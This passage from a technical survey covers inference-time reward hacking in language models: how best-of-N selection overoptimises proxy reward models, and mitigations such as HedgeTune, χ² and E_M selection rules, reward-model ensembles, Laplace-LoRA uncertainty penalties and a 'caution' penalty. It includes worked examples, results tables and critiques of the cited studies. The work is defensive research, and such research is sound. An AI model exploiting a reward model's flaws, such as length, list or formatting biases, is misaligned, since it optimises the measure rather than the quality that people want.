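The same paper uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point where more selection starts to do harm, and tries to prove that there is at most one such point.

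Let q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. Best-of-N has density N·u^(N−1) over ranks, so its expected true quality is

f(N) = ∫ q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

A small increase in N makes the selected answer more likely to come from reward ranks above e^(−1/N) and less likely to come from ranks below it. At N = 16, this boundary is 0.94, so going beyond 16 candidates helps only if the top 6% of answers by reward are better, on a suitably weighted average, than the rest.

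According to the theorem, f either rises throughout, falls throughout or changes direction exactly once, depending on the two ends of the ranking. If true quality rises with rank at the bottom but falls at the top, expected quality rises to a peak and then declines, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The theorem also covers Best-of-Poisson but not soft best-of-N.

The theorem claims to hold for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose that

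q(u) = 1 + u − 1.5u³⁰ + 1.5u¹⁰⁰⁰.

Here quality rises with rank, falls within the top tenth and recovers at the very top. The average of uᵏ under best-of-N is N/(N + k), which gives an expected quality of 1.63 at N = 4, 0.94 at N = 150 and 1.87 at N = 10,000, so the curve turns twice. The proof uses a result about how often an integral can change sign, but applies it to a function that changes with N. The same result supports a narrower claim, that f turns at most once if q(u) rises to a single peak and then falls.

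### How HedgeTune finds the threshold

HedgeTune is the paper's method for choosing N, T or μ. It works in four steps:

1. Collect answers that have both a proxy reward and a measure of true quality.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its rank between 0 and 1.
3. Use these pairs to estimate how expected true quality changes as the setting changes.
4. Search numerically for the setting where this rate of change is zero, and round it to a whole number for best-of-N.

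For best-of-N, the condition in step 4 is

∫ q(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

The best temperature for soft best-of-N is the one at which the covariance between true quality and proxy rank within a pool averages zero, with each candidate weighted by its probability of selection. While the average covariance is positive, lowering the temperature still helps. HedgeTune applies the soft rule to ranks instead of raw rewards, so the temperature it finds doesn't depend on the reward model's scale.

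The paper illustrates the threshold with an example in which true quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. Expected quality under best-of-N is then proportional to N/[(N + 12)(N + 13)], which peaks at N = √(12 · 13), or about 12.5. Expected quality is 0.19 for a random candidate, rises to 0.68 with 12 or 13 candidates, and falls to 0.32 with 80.

The labels for true quality can come from a language-model judge, from a stronger reward model that takes too much compute to run on every candidate, or from tasks with checkable answers. Calibration happens once, before deployment. If the judge favours long answers, some of the added length will count as quality, and HedgeTune will set the selection strength too high.

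With these labels, a developer could also use the subset estimator described earlier to calculate the expected quality for every N, then choose the N with the highest expected quality. This avoids stopping at the wrong turning point when the curve has several.

### What tuning achieved

In one experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking among the highest-scoring summaries. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature had a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N once N reached about 50. True reward was the chance of beating a random summary by at least 10%.

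A more realistic experiment used proxy reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. The researchers applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where best-of-N showed overoptimisation, tuning N, μ or the temperature avoided the decline in gold reward. Some proxies' scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, and for those, picking an answer at random worked best.

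These proxies are very small by current standards. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also reports in its conference slides that tuning helped on two sets of difficult exam questions, MMLU Pro and GPQA, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. None of these experiments measured length.

The 10% gain also overstates the benefit of randomness because it is measured between tuned soft selection and best-of-N at the same large N. Using fewer candidates would also have avoided much of the loss.

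### The χ² rule

Tuning N controls two things at once: how many good answers the pool is likely to contain, and how much the rule trusts the highest scores. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two with a rule called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to draw from the distribution p that maximises

(average reward under p) − β · D(p, π),

where D is the χ² divergence, half the average of (p(y)/π(y) − 1)² over answers from the reference model. The squared term makes it expensive to raise the probability of a few answers by a large factor. The solution is

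p(y) = π(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. An answer with a reward below λ gets no probability, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line, whereas in soft best-of-N it rises exponentially. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max(0, (r − λ)/β) over the candidates is 1.
3. Go through a set of N fresh candidates in random order and accept each with probability max(0, r − λ)/(R − λ), where R is the highest possible reward. Return the first one accepted.
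4. If the rule accepts none, return one more random candidate.

For the five answers with β = 1, the average in step 2 equals 1 when λ is about 2.59. If R is 4.5, the rule always accepts E, accepts D 87% of the time, C 74%, B less than 1%, and never accepts A. For these answers, the target distribution has an expected true quality of 2.26, slightly better than soft best-of-N at any temperature, because it almost never returns the two lowest-scoring answers.

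### What the χ² rule guarantees

The guarantee compares the rule with a hypothetical better model π*. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers. Let C be the average, over π*'s answers, of the ratio between an answer's probability under π* and its probability under the reference model. If π* picked at random from the best 1% of the reference model's answers, C would be 100.

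With enough candidates, the χ² rule's average true reward falls short of π*'s by at most a constant times

√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β.

The second term accounts for being too cautious, and the third accounts for trusting errors in the reward. Setting β = ε/√C balances the two and leaves a bound proportional to √C · ε. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that no rule with the same access to the two models can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

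The bound for best-of-N has two parts. One shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows as √N · ε, because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as probable as under the reference model, which can multiply the mean squared error by N. Even with the ideal N, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 would lower the χ² bound by the same factor, but the best-of-N bound by a factor of only 100.

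The χ² bound also holds however large N becomes. Quality can still fall as N grows, but not below the bound. Choosing the ideal β requires knowing ε and C, which developers usually don't know.

### Tests against best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues tested the rule on questions with checkable answers. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a random candidate from the language model Phi-3-Mini. Best-of-N used 8,192 candidates, and the χ² rule used up to 8,192 with the best β.

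| Reward model | GSM8K, χ² | GSM8K, best-of-N | MMLU, χ² | MMLU, best-of-N | MATH, χ² | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | −5.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 5.6 | 4.1 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.0 | 12.1 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 12.4 | 13.1 | 21.1 | 16.2 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

The χ² rule did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the error margins overlap in all except OASST on GSM8K. The comparison also favours the χ² rule, since β was tuned and N was not.

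*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, a 2026 paper that shares an author with the first, makes this objection, pointing out that well-tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the χ² rule in practice, giving better answers or needing fewer candidates for the same result.

One explanation is that answers to these tasks are either right or wrong. The theory predicts that tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal on such tasks, so the χ² rule has little room to improve. The rule's advantage should appear on open-ended prompts, where length bias also matters most, but the first paper includes only a preliminary study of them.

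### The E_M rule

The 2026 paper also questions how the earlier theory measures success. Most reward models learn from comparisons, so the numerical size of a true reward may mean little. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant also changes the mean squared error, although best-of-N would still make the same choices.

It replaces average true reward with win rate, the chance that the selected answer beats a random one from the reference model, with ties counting as half. It measures the reward model's error by how often the model misjudges such pairs, with half weight when only one side sees a tie. Under these definitions, the paper proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal. Too large an N still causes overoptimisation, so the paper adds a rule based on another divergence:

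E_M(p, π) = Σ max(0, p(y) − M · π(y)).

This is the total probability that p assigns beyond M times what the reference model assigns. An answer adds nothing to this total if p makes it at most M times as probable as the reference model does. The paper proves that a suitably tuned rule of this kind is optimal for win rate and doesn't get worse as N grows. It also shows that the χ² rule can be arbitrarily worse by this measure.

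If the limit allows no excess, picking at random from the top 1/M of answers gives the highest average reward. With M = 16, a system could draw 1,600 candidates and return any of the top 100 with equal probability. Drawing more candidates would give a better estimate of where the top sixteenth begins but would not make selection stricter.

The paper claims that its rule is simpler than earlier ones because it needs no extra training, no estimation while the system runs and little computation beyond best-of-N. This is an advantage over the χ² rule, which has to find λ for every prompt and may reject every candidate. But developers still have to tune M or the strength of the penalty, and they have less reason to use either rule if they can choose N well, because tuned best-of-N is optimal.

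Limits based on rank also don't account for how far ahead the best answer is. The table shows each rule applied to the two hypothetical prompts. The second prompt asks for complete repair instructions, and its best answer is E.

| Rule | Expected quality, first prompt | Expected quality, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| Best-of-N | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| Soft best-of-N, T = 1 | 2.18 | 3.87 |
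| χ² rule, β = 1 | 2.26 | 3.66 |
| Random pick from the top three | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Length penalty of 0.005 per token | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Picking from the top three, the limiting case with M = 5/3, does best of the softer rules on the first prompt but loses a third of the quality on the second. Soft best-of-N loses little on the second prompt because E's reward is 2.75 points above the next highest. The length penalty does best on both prompts because it exactly matches the bias built into the example.

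### Why softer selection shrinks quality along with length

All these rules use only the rewards and the information in the draw about the reference model, so under the joint-normal model they reduce extra length and quality gain in the same proportion.

As before, a candidate whose reward is z standard deviations above average is ρ · σ · z tokens longer than a random one, where ρ is the within-prompt correlation and σ the standard deviation of length. By the same reasoning, it is κ · σ_q · z points better, where κ is the correlation of reward with true quality and σ_q the standard deviation of quality. A rule that chooses from the rewards alone has no other information about length or quality. If its selected answers have an average z of s, then

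extra length = ρ · σ · s, and quality gain = κ · σ_q · s.

Dividing one by the other cancels s. The extra length per point of quality is therefore ρσ/(κσ_q), whichever rule makes the choice. With ρ = 0.3, σ = 100 tokens, κ = 0.6 and σ_q = 1 point, it is always 50 tokens:

| Rule | s | Extra length (tokens) | Quality gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | 2.34 | 70 | 1.4 |
| Best of 16 | 1.77 | 53 | 1.1 |
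| Random pick from the top quarter | 1.27 | 38 | 0.8 |
| Best of 4 | 1.03 | 31 | 0.6 |
| Soft best-of-N, T = σ_r, very large pool | 1.00 | 30 | 0.6 |

Going from 64 candidates to 4 removes 56% of both the extra length and the quality gain. A length penalty uses the length of each answer, so if quality were unrelated to length, the right penalty would remove all 70 extra tokens and slightly increase the gain, to about 1.5 points.

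Softer selection improves the trade-off between length and quality when quality levels off or falls at the highest rewards. In the five-answer example, true quality falls from 3.0 to 2.5 to 1.5 across the three highest rewards, so moving probability away from the top both reduces length and raises quality. If quality only levels off, softening still reduces length with little loss of quality. Softening would also help if length rose more steeply at the highest rewards, because it would then reduce length more than quality.

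A developer has to test whether a real reward model has such a bend. Gao and colleagues' gold scores eventually fell, so their small proxies must have had one. A strong reward model with a modest, steady preference for length may have none within the range of N that the developer uses. Plotting true quality against reward rank would show any bend, but this requires the same labels as HedgeTune.

### A test in robotics

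*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection on simulated robot control. A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements proposed 75 short action sequences at each decision. A second simulator, with deliberate errors, scored them for safety and progress. In two versions of this simulator, the arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. In the third, the predicted positions of objects contained random noise.

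The test covered 60 cases with ten runs each. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of the runs safely and violated a safety constraint in 10.3%. The table compares best-of-75 with the soft setting the researchers highlight for each error.

| Error in the scoring simulator | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
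| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Khattar and colleagues call this a modest mitigation, and no single temperature was best for every error and both measures. The real benefit may be even smaller, because they tried four temperatures on the same runs used to judge the result, and with 600 runs per setting, a difference of about 4 points could be chance. Two of the soft-selection results also exceed the 49.8% that best-of-75 achieved with an error-free simulator, so some of the apparent gain may come from noise or from faults in the scoring rule.

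The experiment also included a separate analysis of 40 cases, in which the researchers considered only actions that the noisy simulator predicted to be safe and chose the one with the most progress. As the number of candidates grew from 5 to 75, the number of decisions where the chosen action was actually unsafe rose from 95 to 161. Because the simulator had predicted that these actions were safe, no filter based on the same predictions could have caught them.

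The researchers also tried changing the weights on safety and progress. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a small set of answers of known quality to weight several models and reports steady gains from more samples. In the robot test, such weights helped greatly in one group of tasks. Across all held-out cases, they made little difference when the simulated arm responded too strongly but made both measures worse when it responded too weakly.

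## Reward-model ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Softer selection relies less on every score, including the accurate ones. Other rules are meant to lower only the doubtful scores. They treat a score as doubtful when several reward models disagree about the answer, or when the answer is unlike those on which the reward model is reliable.

### Combining several scores

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same candidates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways to combine the scores r₁, …, r_k that k models give to one answer:

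- the mean, (1/k) Σ rₘ;
- the worst case, which is the smallest of the k scores;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the k scores from their mean.

Best-of-N then returns the candidate with the highest combined score. Worst-case scoring has no setting to tune, while the variance penalty needs a value for λ.

In the five-answer example, suppose that three reward models produce identical scores for A and for B, but give C, D and E the different scores below. Each answer's mean score equals its reward in the earlier sections.

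| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4.20 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 4.00 | **3.80** | 3.99 |
| D | 4.75 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 3.75 | **4.17** |
| E | 6.50 | 4.50 | 2.50 | **4.50** | 2.50 | 3.17 |

The mean selects E because one model's very high score offsets another's low one. The median also selects E. The worst case selects C, which is the best answer. The variance penalty selects D.

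E wins when λ is below 0.1, D between 0.1 and about 1.8, and C between about 1.8 and about 52. Above that, B wins because every model gives it the same reward. The right λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, so λ = 0.5 would then select C instead of D. A penalty on the standard deviation avoids this problem because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the rewards.

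### Arbitrary constants

A reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant. This constant doesn't affect which answer a single model picks, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that it makes the minimum and the median of several models' scores meaningless.

Adding 3 points to all of model 3's scores doesn't change how it ranks the candidates. But E's lowest score becomes 4.5, compared with 4.25 for D and 4.0 for C, so the worst-case rule now selects E. Selection with the variance penalty also switches to E, because the extra points bring model 3's score for E closer to the other two models' scores. Only selection by the mean is unaffected, because the constant raises every candidate's mean equally.

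Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls that sum towards zero. With finished reward models, a developer could instead subtract each model's average score over the prompt's candidates from its scores. This removes the arbitrary constants but can change which answer is chosen. In the example, the worst-case score would then select D, because model 3 gives lower scores on average and the adjustment raises them relative to the other models' scores.

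### Biases that all the models share

Suppose the three models have the same length bias and score E at 4.6, 4.5 and 4.4. The worst case for E is then 4.4 and its penalised score is 4.50, so both rules return E. Raising λ doesn't help, because E now has the smallest variance of the three answers as well as the highest mean.

The variance between the models' scores reflects only errors that differ from model to model, so it can't reveal a bias that all the models share. Averaging the scores doesn't remove a shared bias either, just as it didn't remove a judge's length bonus in minimum Bayes risk decoding.

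The rules do help if the models differ in how strongly they favour length. Suppose each model measures quality perfectly but adds its own bonus for every token. The worst-case score then ranks answers as the least biased model would. With bonuses of 0.002, 0.005 and 0.008 points per token, the worst-case rule returns C. With bonuses of 0.0045, 0.005 and 0.0055, it still returns E.

Averaging models that share a bias can even lengthen the selected answers. Suppose that each of k models has a within-prompt correlation of ρ with length, and that any two models' rewards have a correlation of c with each other. After scaling the rewards to the same spread, their mean has a correlation with length of

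ρ / √((1 + (k − 1)·c) / k).

With five models, ρ = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the ensemble's correlation with length is 0.39. If the standard deviation of length is 100 tokens, the joint-normal formula gives 91 extra tokens at N = 64, compared with 70 for a single model. The correlation with true quality rises by the same factor, for example from 0.6 to 0.77, because averaging removes random error from the reward but keeps both the signal and the bias the models share. The ensemble therefore selects better answers, but the extra length per point of quality stays the same.

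### The first tests with best-of-N

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* was the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in language models. It followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using small open models. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote the answers, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard, and the main proxy reward models had 44 million parameters.

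The five members of each ensemble had the same training data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. In one version of the experiment, the researchers reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

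At N = 12,500, all three rules had higher gold scores than the average single proxy, by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. The worst case and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation with or without label noise, but the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy. According to the paper, this happens because a single member that greatly overrates an answer can raise the mean enough for that answer to win, as model 1 does for E in the table above.

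The variance penalty worked well for most reasonable values of λ, and best at 0.5. Adding a fourth ensemble member noticeably improved results, but adding a fifth helped little. Ensembles also helped when the proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, though the gains were smaller than the headline figures.

Those headline figures, like the 10% gain from tuned soft selection, compare the rules at the same large N. Drawing fewer candidates might also have avoided part of the loss. The experiment limited answers to 256 tokens, which left little room for length bias. As in other experiments of this design, any length preference in the gold model would count as quality.

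### Different pretraining or different fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that models with the same pretraining also share many errors. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a network learns from general text, before fine-tuning adapts it to a task. The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members differed in pretraining and one whose members had the same pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

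The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model picked the best of 64 summaries, two models with different pretraining chose the same one only 26% of the time, and two with the same pretraining did so 43% of the time.

Reward models also differed in how highly they scored the winning summaries. A random summary had an average reward of 0.67, and the best of 64 had 2.88 according to the model used to select it. Other reward models with the same pretraining gave those winners 2.63 on average, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. About 11% of the apparent gain disappeared when the winners were rescored by models with the same pretraining, and about 24% when they were rescored by models with different pretraining. An ensemble whose members differ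 only in fine-tuning misses some of the overestimation because its members share it.

The table shows win rates against ordinary answers for the largest reward models tested, which had 3 billion parameters. A T5-XXL reward model, with about 11 billion parameters, judged the answers. Answers picked by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on summaries and 77.9% on helpfulness.

| Combination rule | Summaries, N = 64, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, N = 64, pretraining seeds | Helpfulness, N = 32, fine-tuning seeds | Helpfulness, N = 32, pretraining seeds |
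|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Worst case | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Different pretraining helped under every rule, and the plain mean did best in all four columns. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the mean fails under label noise, but the number of candidates may explain the difference. Best-of-N is much more likely to find an answer that one member greatly overrates among 12,500 candidates than among 64. Small, error-prone members may also need a more cautious rule. With the smallest models (220 million parameters), the variance-based and worst-case rules did slightly better than the mean on summaries.

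The T5-XXL judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their biases. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data, as the judge. Single reward models were again significantly worse on both tasks. The advantage of different pretraining was significant for summaries but not for helpfulness.

Few developers can afford to pretrain five models for an ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs. The members can share one network and differ only in the final layer, or they can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In a comparison the paper cites, LoRA ensembles worked better against reward hacking than ensembles of final layers. Another design averages the weights of several reward models into one, so scoring takes no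 longer than with a single model. But members built on the same pretrained network tend to make the same errors.

### Lists and length

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for errors that no ensemble had corrected. They used reinforcement learning to train language models against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, and against each member alone, then measured how the answers changed.

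On the helpfulness task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were formatted as lists, and the share was almost the same for preferred and rejected answers. Lists appeared in roughly half the answers from the model trained against the ensemble, and in about the same share from models trained against three of its members. On the summarisation task, training against the ensemble made summaries twice as long, and the passages they copied from the original post also became about twice as long. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers.

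These changes came from reinforcement learning, which can move a language model much further than best-of-64, but the same preferences would still affect which candidate is chosen. As with rare bold text in the first section, a large pool would usually contain at least one answer with a list, and the ensemble members biased toward lists would all score it higher.

Counting lists in the training data would not have predicted the drift, because preferred and rejected answers used them equally often. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers close to the training data but underestimate it further away, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

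The proposed remedy is more diversity among the ensemble's members. Diversity also explains why the ensemble of translation metrics described earlier worked, since its members overrated different bad translations. For length bias, the useful diversity is in how much the members reward length. A developer can measure this before building the ensemble by comparing each model's within-prompt correlation between reward and length on the candidate answers. If all the correlations are similar and positive, adding another member of the same kind will not help.

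### Uncertainty from one reward model

A single reward model can also give an estimate of its own uncertainty. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that a finite set of comparisons doesn't determine a model's weights exactly. Other weights would fit the data almost as well, and some would give a candidate answer a very different reward.

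Their method, Laplace-LoRA, estimates how much that reward would vary:

1. Train the reward model with LoRA, so that only a small set of weights can change.
2. Measure how quickly the fit to the training comparisons gets worse as these weights move away from their trained values.
3. Represent the plausible weights by a normal distribution centred on the trained values. Its covariance matrix Σ is wide in directions where the fit hardly changes and narrow where it worsens quickly.
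4. For each candidate, compute the gradient g, which lists how much the reward would change with a small change in each weight.
5. Take Λ = gᵀΣg as the variance of the candidate's reward.

The corrected score is either r − k√Λ or r − kΛ, where k sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a reward model has only two adjustable weights, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 0.01 and 1. Answer C has a reward of 4.0 and a gradient of (2, 0.1), so its variance is 4 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.05. Answer E has a reward of 4.5 and a gradient of (1, 1.5), so its variance is 0.01 + 2.25 = 2.26. With k = 0.5, the variance penalty lowers C to 3.98 and E to 3.37. E loses its lead because its reward depends mostly on the weight that the training data left uncertain.

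This penalty may not correct a length bias learned from the data. If annotators chose the longer answer in thousands of comparisons, there is ample data to estimate the weights that reward length, so the estimated variance along that direction is small. More data with the same bias would reduce it further. The method is better suited to answers unlike anything in the training data. Yang and colleagues produced one such answer by excessive reinforcement learning. It repeats phrases about ensuring compliance and integrity, and the proxy scored it at 7.1 while the gold model scored it at −0.9.

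For best-of-N, Yang and colleagues used a 70-million-parameter proxy, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and the same gold reward model as the 2023 ensemble study, with 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary proxy, the gold score eventually fell as N grew. Both uncertainty penalties brought considerable gains, and the variance version was perhaps slightly better at smaller N. Ensembles clearly beat the single proxy, and adding Laplace-LoRA improved them further. The results are given only as curves, so the gains are hard to compare with those from the other methods.

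The combined version takes the mean reward of n models and subtracts k/n times the square root of the sum of their variances. This formula assumes that the models' errors are independent. If five models each have variance Λ, the penalty falls from k√Λ for one model to about 0.45 k√Λ, which is too small when the models share a bias. The formula also ignores disagreement between the models' rewards, which is the signal that ordinary ensembles use.

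### Caution

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty by testing how familiar an answer is. Some reinforcement learning methods encourage exploration through "curiosity", a reward for reaching situations that a second network predicts badly. Yu and colleagues reverse the sign and use "caution", a penalty for answers that a second network predicts badly.

The method works as follows:

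1. Sample ordinary answers from the reference model. These need no labels for quality.
2. Pass them through the first ten layers of the reward model and record the hidden state, T(x, y), that comes out.
3. Train a small network, the predictor P, to reproduce these hidden states from the same prompts and answers.
4. For each new candidate, compute the predictor's error, α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².
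5. Return the candidate with the highest value of r(x, y) − λ·α(x, y).

The predictor should be accurate on answers like those in its training set and inaccurate on unusual ones. The researchers scale the rewards and the errors to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before combining them, so λ depends less on the reward model's scale.

Training used at most 5,000 examples and needed a GPU with 24 GB of memory. At selection time, each candidate needs one pass through the predictor and one through the early layers of the reward model, which takes about as much computation as the reward itself. The method does not need to compare candidates with each other.

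The hidden states have to come from the trained reward model. Yu and colleagues tried random network distillation, an older version of the idea in which the predictor learns to copy a network with random weights. It reached at most 74.9% accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates, while caution reached 81.0% in the same comparison.

The most faithful predictor designs had about half the prediction error of the simpler ones but slightly lower final accuracy (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). A predictor that also reproduces unusual answers well can no longer distinguish them from ordinary ones.

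### Accuracy with 512 candidates

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K's training questions. They then used it on new GSM8K questions, the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table gives each rule's accuracy at its best N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
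|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

With 512 candidates, caution raised GSM8K accuracy by 9.6 points. The gain was only 1.8 points over using the reward alone at its best N, though a developer using caution would not have to find that N. The paper describes accuracy as rising with every increase in N, but its table shows a decline from 82.6% to 81.1%.

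These results come from a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and an old reward model, a DeBERTa network from the OpenAssistant project. Yu and colleagues chose this reward model because it did better in their experiment than two newer ones of similar size (0.6 and 1 billion parameters), which also lost accuracy at large N. In *One Bias After Another*, a reward model of the same type did no better than chance on concise GSM8K solutions. Yu and colleagues didn't test the larger reward models that many developers would use today.

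In one example that directly involves length, a question asks for the difference between the amounts of laundry that Raymond and David do. Raymond does half as much as Sarah, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, a long one with detailed steps, uses half of David's amount and gets 50 instead of the correct 100. The penalty lowered this answer's rank from 1st to 996th. For another question, it raised a concise correct answer from 976th to 1st.

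Yu and colleagues attribute the first answer's original rank to a reward model that scores verbosity as if it were quality. But the instructions also required the answer to end with four hash marks followed by the final number, and it didn't. Typical answers do, so the missing marker probably contributed to the large prediction error. In two other pairs of examples in the paper, the highly rewarded answer also lacks the marker, and the one that the penalty favours has it.

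On the easier problems, the researchers note that most answers contain the right number but some ignore the required format, and that the penalty filters these out. Part of the accuracy gain may therefore come from rejecting answers that were mathematically correct but badly formatted. A program that rejected any answer without the marker would achieve the same with very little computation. The BigBench-Hard results also suggest a formatting problem. Many of the questions offer only a few possible answers, so guessing should score far above 1.7%. The reward model was probably selecting answers from which the grading program couldn't extract a valid choice.

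### When the penalty alone wins

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward. With 512 candidates on BigBench-Hard, adding the reward cut accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model was unreliable on problems much harder than its training problems. The penalty therefore served as a replacement for the reward in this case rather than a correction to it.

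On GSM8K, similarly, the penalty alone accounted for 8.8 of the 9.6 points that caution gained at N = 512. In the tests of different strengths, λ is a mixing weight, where 0 means the reward alone and 1 means the penalty alone. The best value was 0.8, so if the two weights add up to 1, the penalty counted four times as much as the reward. The paper gives its main setting as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 fits the reported results, because accuracy at 0.2 was 72.5%.

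Selecting by the penalty alone returns the candidate that is easiest to predict. This resembles minimum Bayes risk decoding, which also returns a typical answer without using a reward. But caution measures typicality against a training set, so a verbose majority among the current candidates can't by itself make verbosity typical. Tests of caution should therefore include the penalty alone as a baseline. If the penalty alone beats the combined score, the reward model is adding more error than information, and a better reward model would probably help more than a different λ.

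Combining caution with soft best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson or the χ² rule from the previous section gave about the same stability on GSM8K as caution alone.

### Unusual good answers

The predictor's error measures how unusual an answer is, and an answer can be unusual because it is exceptionally good. Suppose the five hypothetical answers have prediction errors of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0, from A to E, on both of the earlier prompts, where C is the best answer to the first and E to the second. Using the rewards and errors without rescaling, the rules return these answers, with true quality in brackets:

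| Rule | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | E (1.5) | E (4.0) |
| Reward − 1 · error | C (3.0) | E (4.0) |
| Reward − 2 · error | C (3.0) | D (2.5) |
| Penalty alone | C (3.0) | C (1.5) |

A moderate penalty selects the best answer on both prompts, because E's large lead in reward on the second prompt outweighs its prediction error. A stronger penalty rules out E even on the second prompt, where it is the best answer.

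Yu and colleagues prove that caution can outperform best-of-N in a simplified setting where the reward model makes only errors that caution can correct. Each answer is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the typical answers used to train the predictor vary along only some of them. Along those dimensions the proxy reward equals the true reward, so all the reward model's errors lie in the others. The prediction error measures how far an answer extends into these other dimensions. With a suitable λ, the loss compared with a perfect judge becomes a negligible share of the attainable reward as N grows.

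Length bias violates this assumption because ordinary answers differ in length. The predictor is trained on both short and long answers, so it can learn to predict both, and a moderately padded answer may have a small error despite an inflated reward. If the reference model usually writes long answers with headings and lists, a short plain answer could have a larger error than a padded one. As with average similarity, the correlation between the penalty and length among answers to the same prompt would show whether the penalty reduces the drift or adds to it.

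Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over from reasoning to safety and alignment tasks, but they tested only questions with checkable answers. On such questions, a correct solution often follows a familiar method and ends in the requested format, so favouring typical answers is a reasonable way to find correct ones. But an essay or advice may be valuable because it contains something most drafts leave out, and the penalty on atypical answers would then lower its score.
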